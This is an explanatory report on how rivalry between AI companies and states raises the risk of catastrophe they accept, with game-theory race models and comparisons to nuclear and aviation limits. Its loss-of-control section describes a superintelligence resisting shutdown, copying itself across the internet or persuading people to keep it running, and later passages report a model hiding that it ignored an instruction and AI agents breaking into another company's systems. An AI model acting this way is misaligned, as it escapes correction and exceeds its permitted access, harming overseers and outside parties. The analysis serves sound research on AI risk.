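# How rivalry between states and companies raises the risk they accept in developing frontier AI

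## What it means to accept more risk because of a rival

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A handful of companies build these systems, most of them in the United States and the rest mainly in China, and both governments look to AI for economic and military strength. Many of the people who lead or work at these companies believe that more advanced systems could escape human control, and that this might end in human extinction. The reason they give most often for building them anyway is that a rival would otherwise do it first.

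Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. When an interviewer asked him on 17 September 2025 how likely AI was to destroy humanity, he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, has given estimates as high as 20%. In July 2025, just after releasing a new model, Musk said he expected a good outcome but had "somewhat reconciled" himself to a bad one, since he would at least like to be alive to see it.

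A year later the subject reached a mass audience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and then at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic and leads its research on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, backed him the same night. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10% and added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

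These figures do not all measure the same thing. Hubinger meant extinction within ten years, while Amodei gave neither a date nor a definition. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, called 10% a reasonable estimate that same week but also said that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, complains in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that such claims need to be open to disproof. Even if the estimates are poor, the puzzle remains, because a person who believes in a 10% chance of extinction and keeps building has accepted that chance.

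The speakers may not, however, believe their own numbers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that critics widely read Hubinger's post as a gaffe or as "fear marketing", because Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. But the sale cannot explain why Hinton, who works for none of these companies, gives much the same odds. Coxon also claims that executives express more fear in private than to the press.

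Broader groups of specialists give lower figures than insiders do. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. The puzzle remains even at the lowest of these figures, because a 2% chance of losing a tenth of the 8.3 billion people alive is an expected loss of more than 16 million lives.

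### Loss of control and accepted risk

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests a gap as wide as the one between people and fieldmice. Some researchers expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, because AI that can do AI research could help design a better successor, which would design the next one faster still. Others doubt that it would follow so quickly.

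Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. This could happen without any malice from the AI, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and controls resources. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would therefore have reason to resist a shutdown. Rendall and colleagues write that it might copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* mentions a milder version, in which nobody has to die but people gradually hand decisions to machines until they can no longer shape their own future. Misuse is a separate danger, in which a person directs the AI to do harm, for instance by designing a virus.

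A country that wins the race to build superintelligence but cannot control it shares the fate of the country it beat, whereas in most contests between states or firms the winner at least keeps what it won.

Accepted risk, or risk tolerance, is the highest probability of catastrophe at which an actor still chooses to go ahead. A company that would launch a system at a 5% risk but not at 6% has an accepted risk of 5%. How much risk an actor will accept depends on what it expects to happen if it refuses. Almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, according to Axios, but a passenger who declines a flight loses only a trip. The leaders of a government or company may accept more risk to build AGI because they believe they could otherwise lose everything that a less cautious rival stands to gain.

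### How a rival raises the danger

A developer deciding whether to go ahead compares the risk it will tolerate with the risk it believes it faces. The actual risk doesn't affect that decision, but it does affect what happens afterwards. Competition can change all three, and people who argue about AI races often fail to distinguish these changes.

A common complaint is that rivals make each other reckless, meaning that each accepts more risk because of the other. In a strategy paper that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" of AI. The officials they imagine know the odds and accept them because falling behind looks worse. Coxon wrote that his former colleagues at Anthropic likewise understand the stakes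 well but are "locked in a race to get there first".

A rival can also change how risky a company believes its model is. Suppose a company moves a launch forward because of a competitor's announcement, and three weeks before the new date an engineer finds a test in which the model ignored an instruction and hid that it had done so. The engineer can read the result as a quirk of the test or as a warning. Reading it as a quirk keeps the launch on schedule, so people at the company accept evidence for that reading more readily. Their estimate of the risk ends up lower than it would have been without the deadline, even though nobody lied or decided to take a bigger gamble. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning.

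It is hard to prove in any real case that competition has lowered someone's estimate of the risk. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Competition may have dulled their judgement, or they may have weighed the arguments and found them weak. Low estimates are also common among people with no launch to protect. Outsiders can rarely tell whether an estimate would stay the same if the rival vanished. Incentives can also raise estimates, and critics who talk of fear marketing are in effect accusing Anthropic's staff of estimates that are conveniently high.

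Rivalry can also raise the risk by leaving less time for safety work. Suppose that safety researchers need five years to learn how to align a superintelligence, and that without a race the technology is eight years away. If rival companies pour in money and cut the eight years to three, the AI arrives two years before anyone knows how to control it, even if every company has kept its safety team, its tests and its honest estimate of the danger. The real risk has gone up though nobody chose to raise it. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to shorten the time for alignment work in this way, and also to draw money and people away from it. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress raises risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. The panel put the risk at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one, but part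 of that gap must come from more powerful AI rather than from haste. AI in the slow scenario is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

The shifts compound, as this example with invented numbers shows. A developer with no competitor would accept a 5% risk, but it correctly estimates the risk at 12%, so it waits. Then a rival appears. The developer will now accept a 15% risk rather than lose, wishful thinking lowers its estimate to 8%, and the shorter schedule raises the actual risk to 20%. It goes ahead because its estimate is well below its limit, but the actual risk is higher than it would knowingly have accepted even with a rival.

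These problems need different remedies. An outside evaluator with no stake in the launch can correct a risk estimate that is too low because a low figure was convenient, but can do little about officials who know the true figure and intend to proceed. Better estimates and more cautious officials also can't restore the years of research time lost to a race.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

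People who defend racing often say that stopping alone would make no sense. Whether stopping together would make sense, and would last, depends on what each side would do if it knew the other had stopped. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, has two standard models of this problem.

Imagine two sides, A and B. Each can hold back, which means developing AI slowly and with full precautions, or race. The numbers in the tables rank the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking first and B's second. This is the prisoner's dilemma:

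| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same goes for B. Both race and get 2 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is called the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two prisoners who each gain by informing on the other. Trust doesn't solve the problem, because a side that fully believed the other's promise would still gain by breaking its own. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty for cheating that outweighs the gain.

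The stag hunt, or trust dilemma, is named after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. In it, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A's best outcome is mutual restraint, so A wants to hold back if B does, but still prefers to race if B races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one they reach depends on what each side expects the other to do. Two sides that would both rather avoid a race can still end up in one because neither is sure the other will hold back. The remedy is assurance, meaning good evidence that the other side is holding back.

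The payoff tables for the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt differ only in how each side ranks racing alone against mutual restraint. A side that races alone is almost certain to win, but it still has to survive its own AI. A government that thinks loss of control is unlikely ranks racing alone first, which puts it in a prisoner's dilemma. One that thinks loss of control is likely enough would prefer that nobody raced, which puts it in a stag hunt. Wishful thinking about the danger can therefore turn a stag hunt, which could be resolved by assuring each side that the other will hold back, into a prisoner's dilemma, where each side would race even with that assurance.

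Some of the people involved write as if they were in a stag hunt. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing everyone at once. A small poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026 also found support for slowing down. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that nearly 40% wanted slower development of the most powerful models and 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, while a quarter would keep the present pace. But neither group decides what companies or governments do, and the people who decide may rank the outcomes differently.

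Both tables are also much simpler than the real contest, in which many players watch one another and adjust from month to month. The tables have only two players, who each choose once between full caution and an outright race, with nothing in between.

### The actors, and where the contest stands in late 2026

The governments of the United States and China matter most. A frontier developer is a company or state project building the most capable AI models of its time. The American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and the best-known Chinese ones include DeepSeek and Alibaba. Neither a country nor a company has a single will, and people within a company have different things at stake. Chief executives set the pace and answer to investors, who have put in large sums and want a return. The staff do the work, often hold shares, and can protest or leave. Drake Thomas, who works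 at Anthropic, wrote in a post collected by Zeteo that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, so even some people near the top want a way to slow development that their own companies do not have.

In late 2026 the American companies are still developing frontier AI despite open alarm about it. The employees who signed the July statement wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Over the summer some 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) inside OpenAI broke into another company's systems to solve a problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). President Donald Trump insists that the United States is ahead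 of China. Rendall and colleagues note that he proclaims "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but they doubt that China is racing for superintelligence at all. His administration has limited regulation by the states and, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), prefers a voluntary scheme in which developers let intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release. It has intervened more forcefully at least once, on 12 June, when it suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The companies have also shown some restraint. Anthropic, for example, withheld its Mythos model. On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. He expects that people will "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment than they have now.

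## How a rival changes one actor's calculation

Suppose a government or company can build a superintelligence now, at some risk of losing control of it, or wait until it knows how to build a safe one. If it has no rival and loses nothing by waiting, it should wait, however small the risk. A rival makes waiting dangerous too, because the rival may build one first and lose control of it. A short calculation shows how much risk the actor should accept, given what it believes about the rival and how badly it wants to win.

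### The formula

The calculation depends on the value the actor gives to each way the contest can end. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that models a contest between two states, sets the value of a safe win at 1. A safe loss, in which the rival wins and keeps control of its AI, is worth 1 − W. W is the winner's advantage, which ranges from 0, if the actor doesn't mind who wins, to 1, if the loser gets nothing. A catastrophe is worth −C for both states. The illustration below uses these payoffs but gives the actor a simpler choice than the preprint does.

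If the actor builds now, it wins for certain, but with probability p its AI causes a catastrophe. On average, building is worth

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−C) = 1 − p(1 + C).

If the actor waits, its own AI will be safe and the delay costs it nothing, but with probability q the rival gets there first. The rival's AI then causes a catastrophe with probability r. On average, waiting is worth

(1 − q) × 1 + q[(1 − r)(1 − W) − rC] = 1 − q[r(1 + C) + W(1 − r)].

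The two options are equally good when p equals

p* = q[r + W(1 − r)/(1 + C)].

This is the actor's accepted risk, and it should build only if it thinks its own risk is lower.

The term 1 + C is the difference in value, to the actor, between a safe win and a catastrophe. If C is 9, that difference is 10, ten times the difference between a safe win and a defeat that leaves the actor with nothing. Suppose an actor with this view thinks the rival has an 80% chance of getting there first and, if it does, a 20% chance of losing control. If the loser gets nothing, the accepted risk is 0.8 × (0.2 + 0.8/10), or about 22%. The table shows how the accepted risk changes with the actor's beliefs and values.

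| Situation | q | r | W | C | Accepted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless rival, loser gets nothing | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 9 | 22% |
| Same, but the actor doesn't mind losing safely | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 9 | 16% |
| Rival certain to keep control, loser gets nothing | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 8% |
| Reckless rival, far worse catastrophe | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 99 | 17% |
| No rival | 0 | – | – | – | 0% |

### The rival's recklessness and the fear of defeat

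The formula contains two separate reasons for accepting risk. One is the rival's recklessness, which contributes q × r, or 16% in the main example. This is the chance of a catastrophe if the actor does nothing. If the actor builds at a 16% risk, the total risk stays the same and only its source changes, so even an actor with no wish to win would accept 16%. The size of C does not affect this part, because the same catastrophe appears on both sides of the comparison.

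The other reason is the loss from being beaten, which adds about 6 percentage points to the accepted risk in the main example. Here the actor does make the world more dangerous, raising everyone's risk from 16% to 22% in return for victory. The size of the increase depends on how the actor ranks defeat against catastrophe. With C at 99, the fear of defeat adds less than one point. With C at 0 and W at 1, defeat is as bad as catastrophe, which is roughly the view behind the slogan "Better dead than Red", and the accepted risk rises to 80%.

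An actor can therefore lower its rival's accepted risk by becoming safer itself. If the actor in the main example learned that its rival had a 5% chance of losing control rather than 20%, its own accepted risk would drop from 22% to under 12%. This is a reason to share safety techniques with a competitor and to let the competitor see that they work. But *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, because selfish actors will take larger gambles than would be good for humanity. A technique that cuts such an actor's risk from 30% to 15% may lead it to build when it would otherwise have waited.

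Because of the same term, an actor accepts more risk when it thinks its rival is more dangerous. An actor that puts the rival's risk at 50% accepts a 44% risk itself. Two competitors can each believe that the other is more reckless and use that belief to justify a gamble, though at most one of them is right.

### "They will build it anyway"

Now suppose that neither side is more careful than the other, so that r equals p. Building is then the better choice only if

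q × W(1 − p) > (1 − q) × p(1 + C).

The left side is what the actor gains if the rival was about to finish first. The danger would have been the same either way, but the actor has avoided losing the race in the case where the rival's AI turns out to be safe. The right side is what the actor loses if the rival was not about to finish first, because it has then exposed everyone to a risk of catastrophe that nobody would otherwise have taken.

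If the risk is 20%, C is 9 and the loser gets nothing, the actor should build only if it thinks the rival has more than about a 71% chance of building first. If C is 99, that threshold rises to about 96%. The next table gives the threshold at other levels of risk.

| Risk of catastrophe, whoever builds | Needed confidence, C = 9 | Needed confidence, C = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 84% |
| 20% | 71% | 96% |
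| 50% | 91% | 99% |

People's estimates of the risk differ enough to fall anywhere in this table. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median of about 50% among the audience at a public event at Harvard before it began, compared with 5% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and attributes part of the difference to the audience having chosen to come. Roussel and colleagues assume 15% for a state that races. They cite surveys in which between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome on that scale, and in which an older group put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. Neither result yields 15% directly, so the figure is a judgement. An actor who puts the risk at 5% and sets C at 9 can justify building even if the rival probably won't build it. An actor who takes the danger as seriously as many people inside the companies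 say they do can justify building only if the rival is almost certain to build it anyway.

When q is 1, the right side of the inequality is zero, so the size of the catastrophe, C, no longer matters. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives a similar result from a more elaborate model, in which two players watch the value of the technology change over time and choose when to deploy it. A catastrophe would hit both players whoever caused it, so it does not affect the choice between deploying and waiting, and rational players deploy even when the expected result is negative. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. He concludes that no catastrophe is large enough to deter the players, and he expects that smaller disasters along the way would not deter anyone either.

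That conclusion assumes that the rival will accelerate, and Tan says he is modelling a race already under way, in which this is the default. But if the actor has a little doubt about the rival, C affects the decision again. At a 20% risk and with C at 99, an actor who is 95% sure that the rival will accelerate should still wait. The remaining 5% is enough, because in those cases the actor alone would cause any disaster.

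### Whether one side's pause changes the other's chances

The q in the formula is the chance that the rival gets there first *if the actor waits*, but most evidence about rivals comes from periods when nobody is waiting. Roussel and colleagues give the example of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which argued that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute cited Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. His announcement is good evidence that Alibaba wants to compete with American companies that are racing, but much weaker evidence of what Alibaba or the Chinese government would do if those companies stopped.

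A pause could lower q if the rival is racing mainly out of fear. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing, argue that the United States should avoid provoking it to start. If they are right, American policy partly determines q, which American officials use to justify that policy. They also report that some analysts think espionage would make any lead short-lived. If so, a leader that pauses also leaves its rival less to steal. A rival under less pressure might also take more care, which would lower r. In the main example, a pause that cut q from 80% to 50% would lower the accepted risk from 22% to 14%. If the pause also halved r to 10%, the accepted risk would be 9.5%.

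A pause by the leader could also raise q. A laggard that had given up may see its chance when the leader stops, and Roussel and colleagues find conditions in which a laggard races against a leader that has paused. If q rose to 95%, the accepted risk would be 27%. The evidence for either effect is thin. Rendall and colleagues reason from how states behave in arms races and from China's present conduct, not from observations of what a rival does when the leader pauses. Assuming that q stays fixed is also a guess, and it favours building.

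The calculation also depends on who is pausing. If a company has four rivals, each with an independent one-in-three chance of beating it, then q, the chance that at least one of them does, is 80%. Persuading one rival to stop lowers q only to 70%. A government that can stop all its own companies removes several competitors at once.

The formula also favours building because it assumes that the actor who builds now is certain to win. Roussel and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model, two evenly matched states that both race each win half the time, and a state that pauses while the other races still wins about 18% of the time if both are fairly sure what the technology requires. If the risk is 15% and the loser gets nothing, pausing alone is the better choice once C exceeds about 9. If racing guaranteed victory, C would have to exceed about 24. A state that may well lose even if it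 races should therefore accept less risk than the simple formula suggests.

### The limits for reactors and airliners

Regulators of other dangerous technologies set limits thousands of times lower than these. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a guideline that a reactor should have less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of releasing a large amount of radioactive material. In 1990 it endorsed a benchmark of less than 1 in 10,000 per year for damage to the reactor's core, which does not always lead to a release. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* recounts how the commission arrived at these numbers and declined to make them licensing requirements because the calculations behind them were too uncertain. In Britain, a plant is "unacceptable" if it exposes a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000,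 and "broadly acceptable" if that risk is below 1 in a million, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024).

The best-known figure for airliners is one in a billion. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects each failure that could destroy an aircraft to have about that probability, or less, per flight hour. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the number to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials started from roughly one severe accident per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of those came from the aircraft's systems, or one per 10 million hours. They assumed the systems could fail catastrophically in at most a hundred ways and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave one in a billion for each. The FAA describes the figure as an aid to engineering judgement, not a target for the accident rate. Manufacturers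 can't rely on the number alone, because the FAA also requires that no single failure, however unlikely, can bring down the aircraft.

These limits apply per year or per flight hour, while the risk of building a superintelligence is taken once, so a fair comparison has to add up the risk over many years. A hundred reactors that ran for 60 years at exactly the NRC's limit would together have about a 0.6% chance of at least one large release. The accepted risk of 22% is almost 40 times as high, and an accident with superintelligence would affect everyone on Earth. The reactor and aviation figures are also based on decades of records of how parts fail. Nobody has such records for superintelligence, which would normally be a reason for a wider safety margin.

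Nuclear regulators consider the alternatives to a reactor, although a defender of racing can reply, with some justification, that they may reject one without fearing that someone else will build a worse one next door. One of the NRC's two safety goals is that nuclear power should be no more dangerous to society than other viable ways of generating electricity. In 1980 its advisers estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, and they proposed rejecting any reactor expected to cause more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output. A superintelligence project held to the NRC's goal could be about as dangerous as what would happen without it, which is a 16% risk in the main example, but it could not add another 6 percentage points in order to win.

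AI companies have not always said what limit on risk they use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one company's published safety policy at 7% for setting a risk tolerance, because the policy never states one. The evaluators ask for a maximum for each kind of risk, expressed as a probability and a severity, as the nuclear and aviation limits are.

### What the formula leaves out

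The formula relies on the actor's own estimates, and wishful thinking can bias all of them toward building. Errors that each seem plausible can together change the decision. Suppose the true values are p = 15%, q = 50% and r = 10%. With C at 9 and W at 1, the accepted risk is 9.5%, so the actor should wait. If it instead believes that p is 12%, q is 65% and r is 15%, its accepted risk rises to 15%, so it builds.

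The formula also includes only the actor's own gains and losses. People in a third country may care little which superpower wins, so their W is close to 0 and they would accept no more than the 16% risk they already face, yet they bear the extra 6 points too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, found a similar split between those who bear AI risks and those who can reduce them. The experts judged users and other affected people the most vulnerable, and developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies the most responsible for addressing the risks. Tan finds that even with only two players, each deploys too early because it counts the damage to itself but ignores equal damage to the other. He proposes making developers liable for the harm and requiring the winner to share the prize, which would lower W. Tan argues that liability would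 deter developers even though nobody could collect damages after an extinction, because a developer can't know beforehand whether people would survive a failure.

Finally, waiting can itself cause a loss, because a safe superintelligence might cure diseases that will kill many people during the delay. If that loss is L, measured against a safe win worth 1, then even an actor with no rival should accept a risk of up to L/(1 + C). With L at 0.5 and C at 9, that is 5%. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the question from the standpoint of people now alive and compares building to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". He finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. For someone who expects to die before a safe version arrives, the formula gives an acceptable risk close to 100%, because they would lose almost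 everything by waiting (L is close to 1) and only a few remaining years in a catastrophe (C is close to 0).

Even on these assumptions, Bostrom concludes that it is often best to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). A developer can take that pause only if no rival is close enough to take advantage of it. The result also depends on counting only people who already exist. Anyone who gives weight to the generations that extinction would prevent will set C far higher, and the risk worth accepting for speed shrinks towards zero.

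## How each side's shortcuts provoke the other's

The calculation in the last section holds the rival's recklessness fixed, but the rival is making the same calculation. If company B shortens its safety tests to catch up with company A, B becomes more dangerous and closer to winning. Both changes give A a reason to accept more risk, so A shortens its own tests, and B has to respond in turn. To find where this ends, we have to solve for both sides' choices together.

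*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how each side's shortcuts provoke the other's, using a model simple enough to work through by hand. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute first released the paper as a technical report, and a journal published it in 2016. Many later models build on it.

### The model

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The outcome depends only on the winner's AI, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

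A safe win is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins. At e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, μ, determines how much ability counts compared with corner-cutting. A team gains one point by dropping all precautions. That is enough for the weakest possible team to match the strongest if μ is 1, but it closes only a quarter of the gap if μ is 4.

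Suppose that e is 1, A is 0.3 points more capable than B, and both know this. Both start at full safety. B lowers its safety to just under 0.7 and takes the lead. A lowers its own safety a little to get back in front, B cuts again, and so on. Each cut is a sensible reply to the one before. The cuts stop only when B has no precautions left. By then A's safety is down to 0.3, so A wins the race with a 70% chance of disaster.

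With e at 0.5, B gives up sooner. Once A has cut its safety to 0.6, B can win only by going below 0.3, and winning would then be worth less than 0.3 to B on average. Letting A win is worth 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, so B gains nothing by cutting safety further. The risk is then 40%. B loses the race at either level of enmity and never builds the AI, but there would have been no danger without B in the race.

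The teams' choices settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Armstrong and colleagues calculate this equilibrium, and the chance of disaster at it, under different assumptions about how much the teams know about one another.

### When no team knows who is ahead

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all n teams are in the same position. They therefore choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

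Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, because the winner would have safety of about s in either case. The cut therefore gains the team

(ε/μ) × es.

The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, which matters only if it wins. That costs it

ε × (1/n).

At the equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

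s = μ/(en),

or full safety if μ/(en) is more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If e falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the risk disappears.

Each extra team adds danger because a team suffers from its own recklessness only when it wins. With five teams, each expects to win one race in five, so in the other four its precautions would have made no difference to the outcome.

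### Why knowing more can raise the risk

In the private-information version, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A team with capability x then chooses

s = x/(en − e + 1),

again up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams can afford to be careful because they will probably win anyway, while weak teams cut corners. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team's safety is half its capability. The stronger of two random teams has an average capability of two-thirds, so the winner's safety averages one-third and the risk is about 67%.

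In the public-information version, every team knows everyone's capability. The winner's safety then equals Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. In the example of A and B above, a lead of 0.3 gave a safety of 0.3 at e = 1 and 0.6 at e = 0.5. Two random teams are one-third of a point apart on average, so with μ and e at 1 the risk is again about 67%.

The table gives the chance of disaster that follows from these rules in several situations.

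| Situation | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
| Two teams, μ = 4, e = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Five teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The risk is lowest in every row when the teams know nothing, because a team then can't tell whether a small cut in safety would decide the race, and usually it wouldn't. Once a team knows its rival is just behind, it can see that a small cut will be decisive. Public knowledge also reveals some lopsided races, in which the leader has less reason to cut safety, but those are less common. With two teams and μ at 1, the lead is under half a point three times out of four.

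Private knowledge does harm in a different way, most clearly when enmity is low. If e is 0.1 and both teams take full precautions, only a team with capability below 0.1 gains from a small cut in safety. But its cut lets it overtake slightly stronger teams, which then cut to stay ahead, and so on up to the most capable teams. At the equilibrium, a team with capability 0.5 has a safety level of about 0.45. At that level it beats half of its possible rivals. If it raised its safety to just 0.5, it would beat none, and the rivals it used to beat are less careful than it is. So even teams that hardly mind losing cut corners, to stop less careful teams from winning.

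Whether a race is more dangerous when teams know only their own ability or when they know everyone's depends on the enmity between them and on how much ability affects who wins. When ability matters a lot, races are dangerous more often if abilities are public, because the top two teams only need to be close in ability, whereas if abilities are private, every team has to be weak.

Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to the no-information case, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. That no longer describes the race well, because every release shows competitors much of what a company can do, although companies may keep more capable models in-house.

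### How much enmity the high numbers need

The rows with e at 1 describe teams for which defeat is as bad as disaster. Few people who fear extinction would say that. Enmity is the winner's advantage, W, divided by the whole distance between a safe win and a catastrophe, so in the terms of the last section

e = W/(1 + C).

In that section's main example, where W was 1 and C was 9, e is only 0.1, as in the table's third row. If the teams know nothing about their capabilities, none would cut corners unless there were more than ten teams. With private knowledge, however, two teams still run a 39% risk.

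Anyone who quotes the 67% or 80% figures as a forecast is therefore assuming the "Better dead than Red" view of defeat. The model is more useful for showing what raises or lowers the risk. Lower enmity reduces the risk in all three versions, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

More teams usually raise the risk. The exception is when each team knows only its own ability and ability counts for a lot, because a large field is likely to contain at least one team strong enough to be careful and still win. If enmity between teams (e) is 0.5 and the importance of ability (μ) is 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

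A recent working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn models companies that divide a budget between speed and safety. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they too find that each company spends a larger share on speed as more companies enter. They also find that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors do best to slow down as well. A public project that put safety first could have the same effect on private companies. In either case, a rival that doubts the commitment has no reason to slow down.

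### Luck and secrecy

The highest score always wins in Armstrong and colleagues' model, so even the smallest cut can decide a close race. Real research depends partly on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add a number for how decisive a lead is, which they call m. The probability that state 1 beats state 2 is

1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)),

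where the lead is state 1's score minus state 2's. A lead of 0.1 wins 62% of the time if m is 5, 73% if m is 10 and over 99% if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the public version of the game turns into Armstrong and colleagues' model.

A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because cutting corners does more to improve the chance of winning. When luck matters more, states have less reason to cut corners, and whether private or public knowledge is more dangerous can change. With enmity at 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous only when m, the decisiveness of the race, is above 6, the point at which a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. Below that, public knowledge helps more by showing weak states that they can't catch up than it harms by alerting states that are closely matched. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the missile race of the 1950s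 as an example of harmful secrecy, when the United States wrongly believed that it was far behind and built up rapidly.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness about capabilities is safer early in a race, when nobody is sure what works, and riskier near the finish. Applying this to AI means judging how near the finish is, which is one of the things people disagree about most. A developer that wrongly believes more computing power will reliably produce a more capable model will cut corners as if computing power decided the race, even if luck turns out to decide it. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore warn against unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress.

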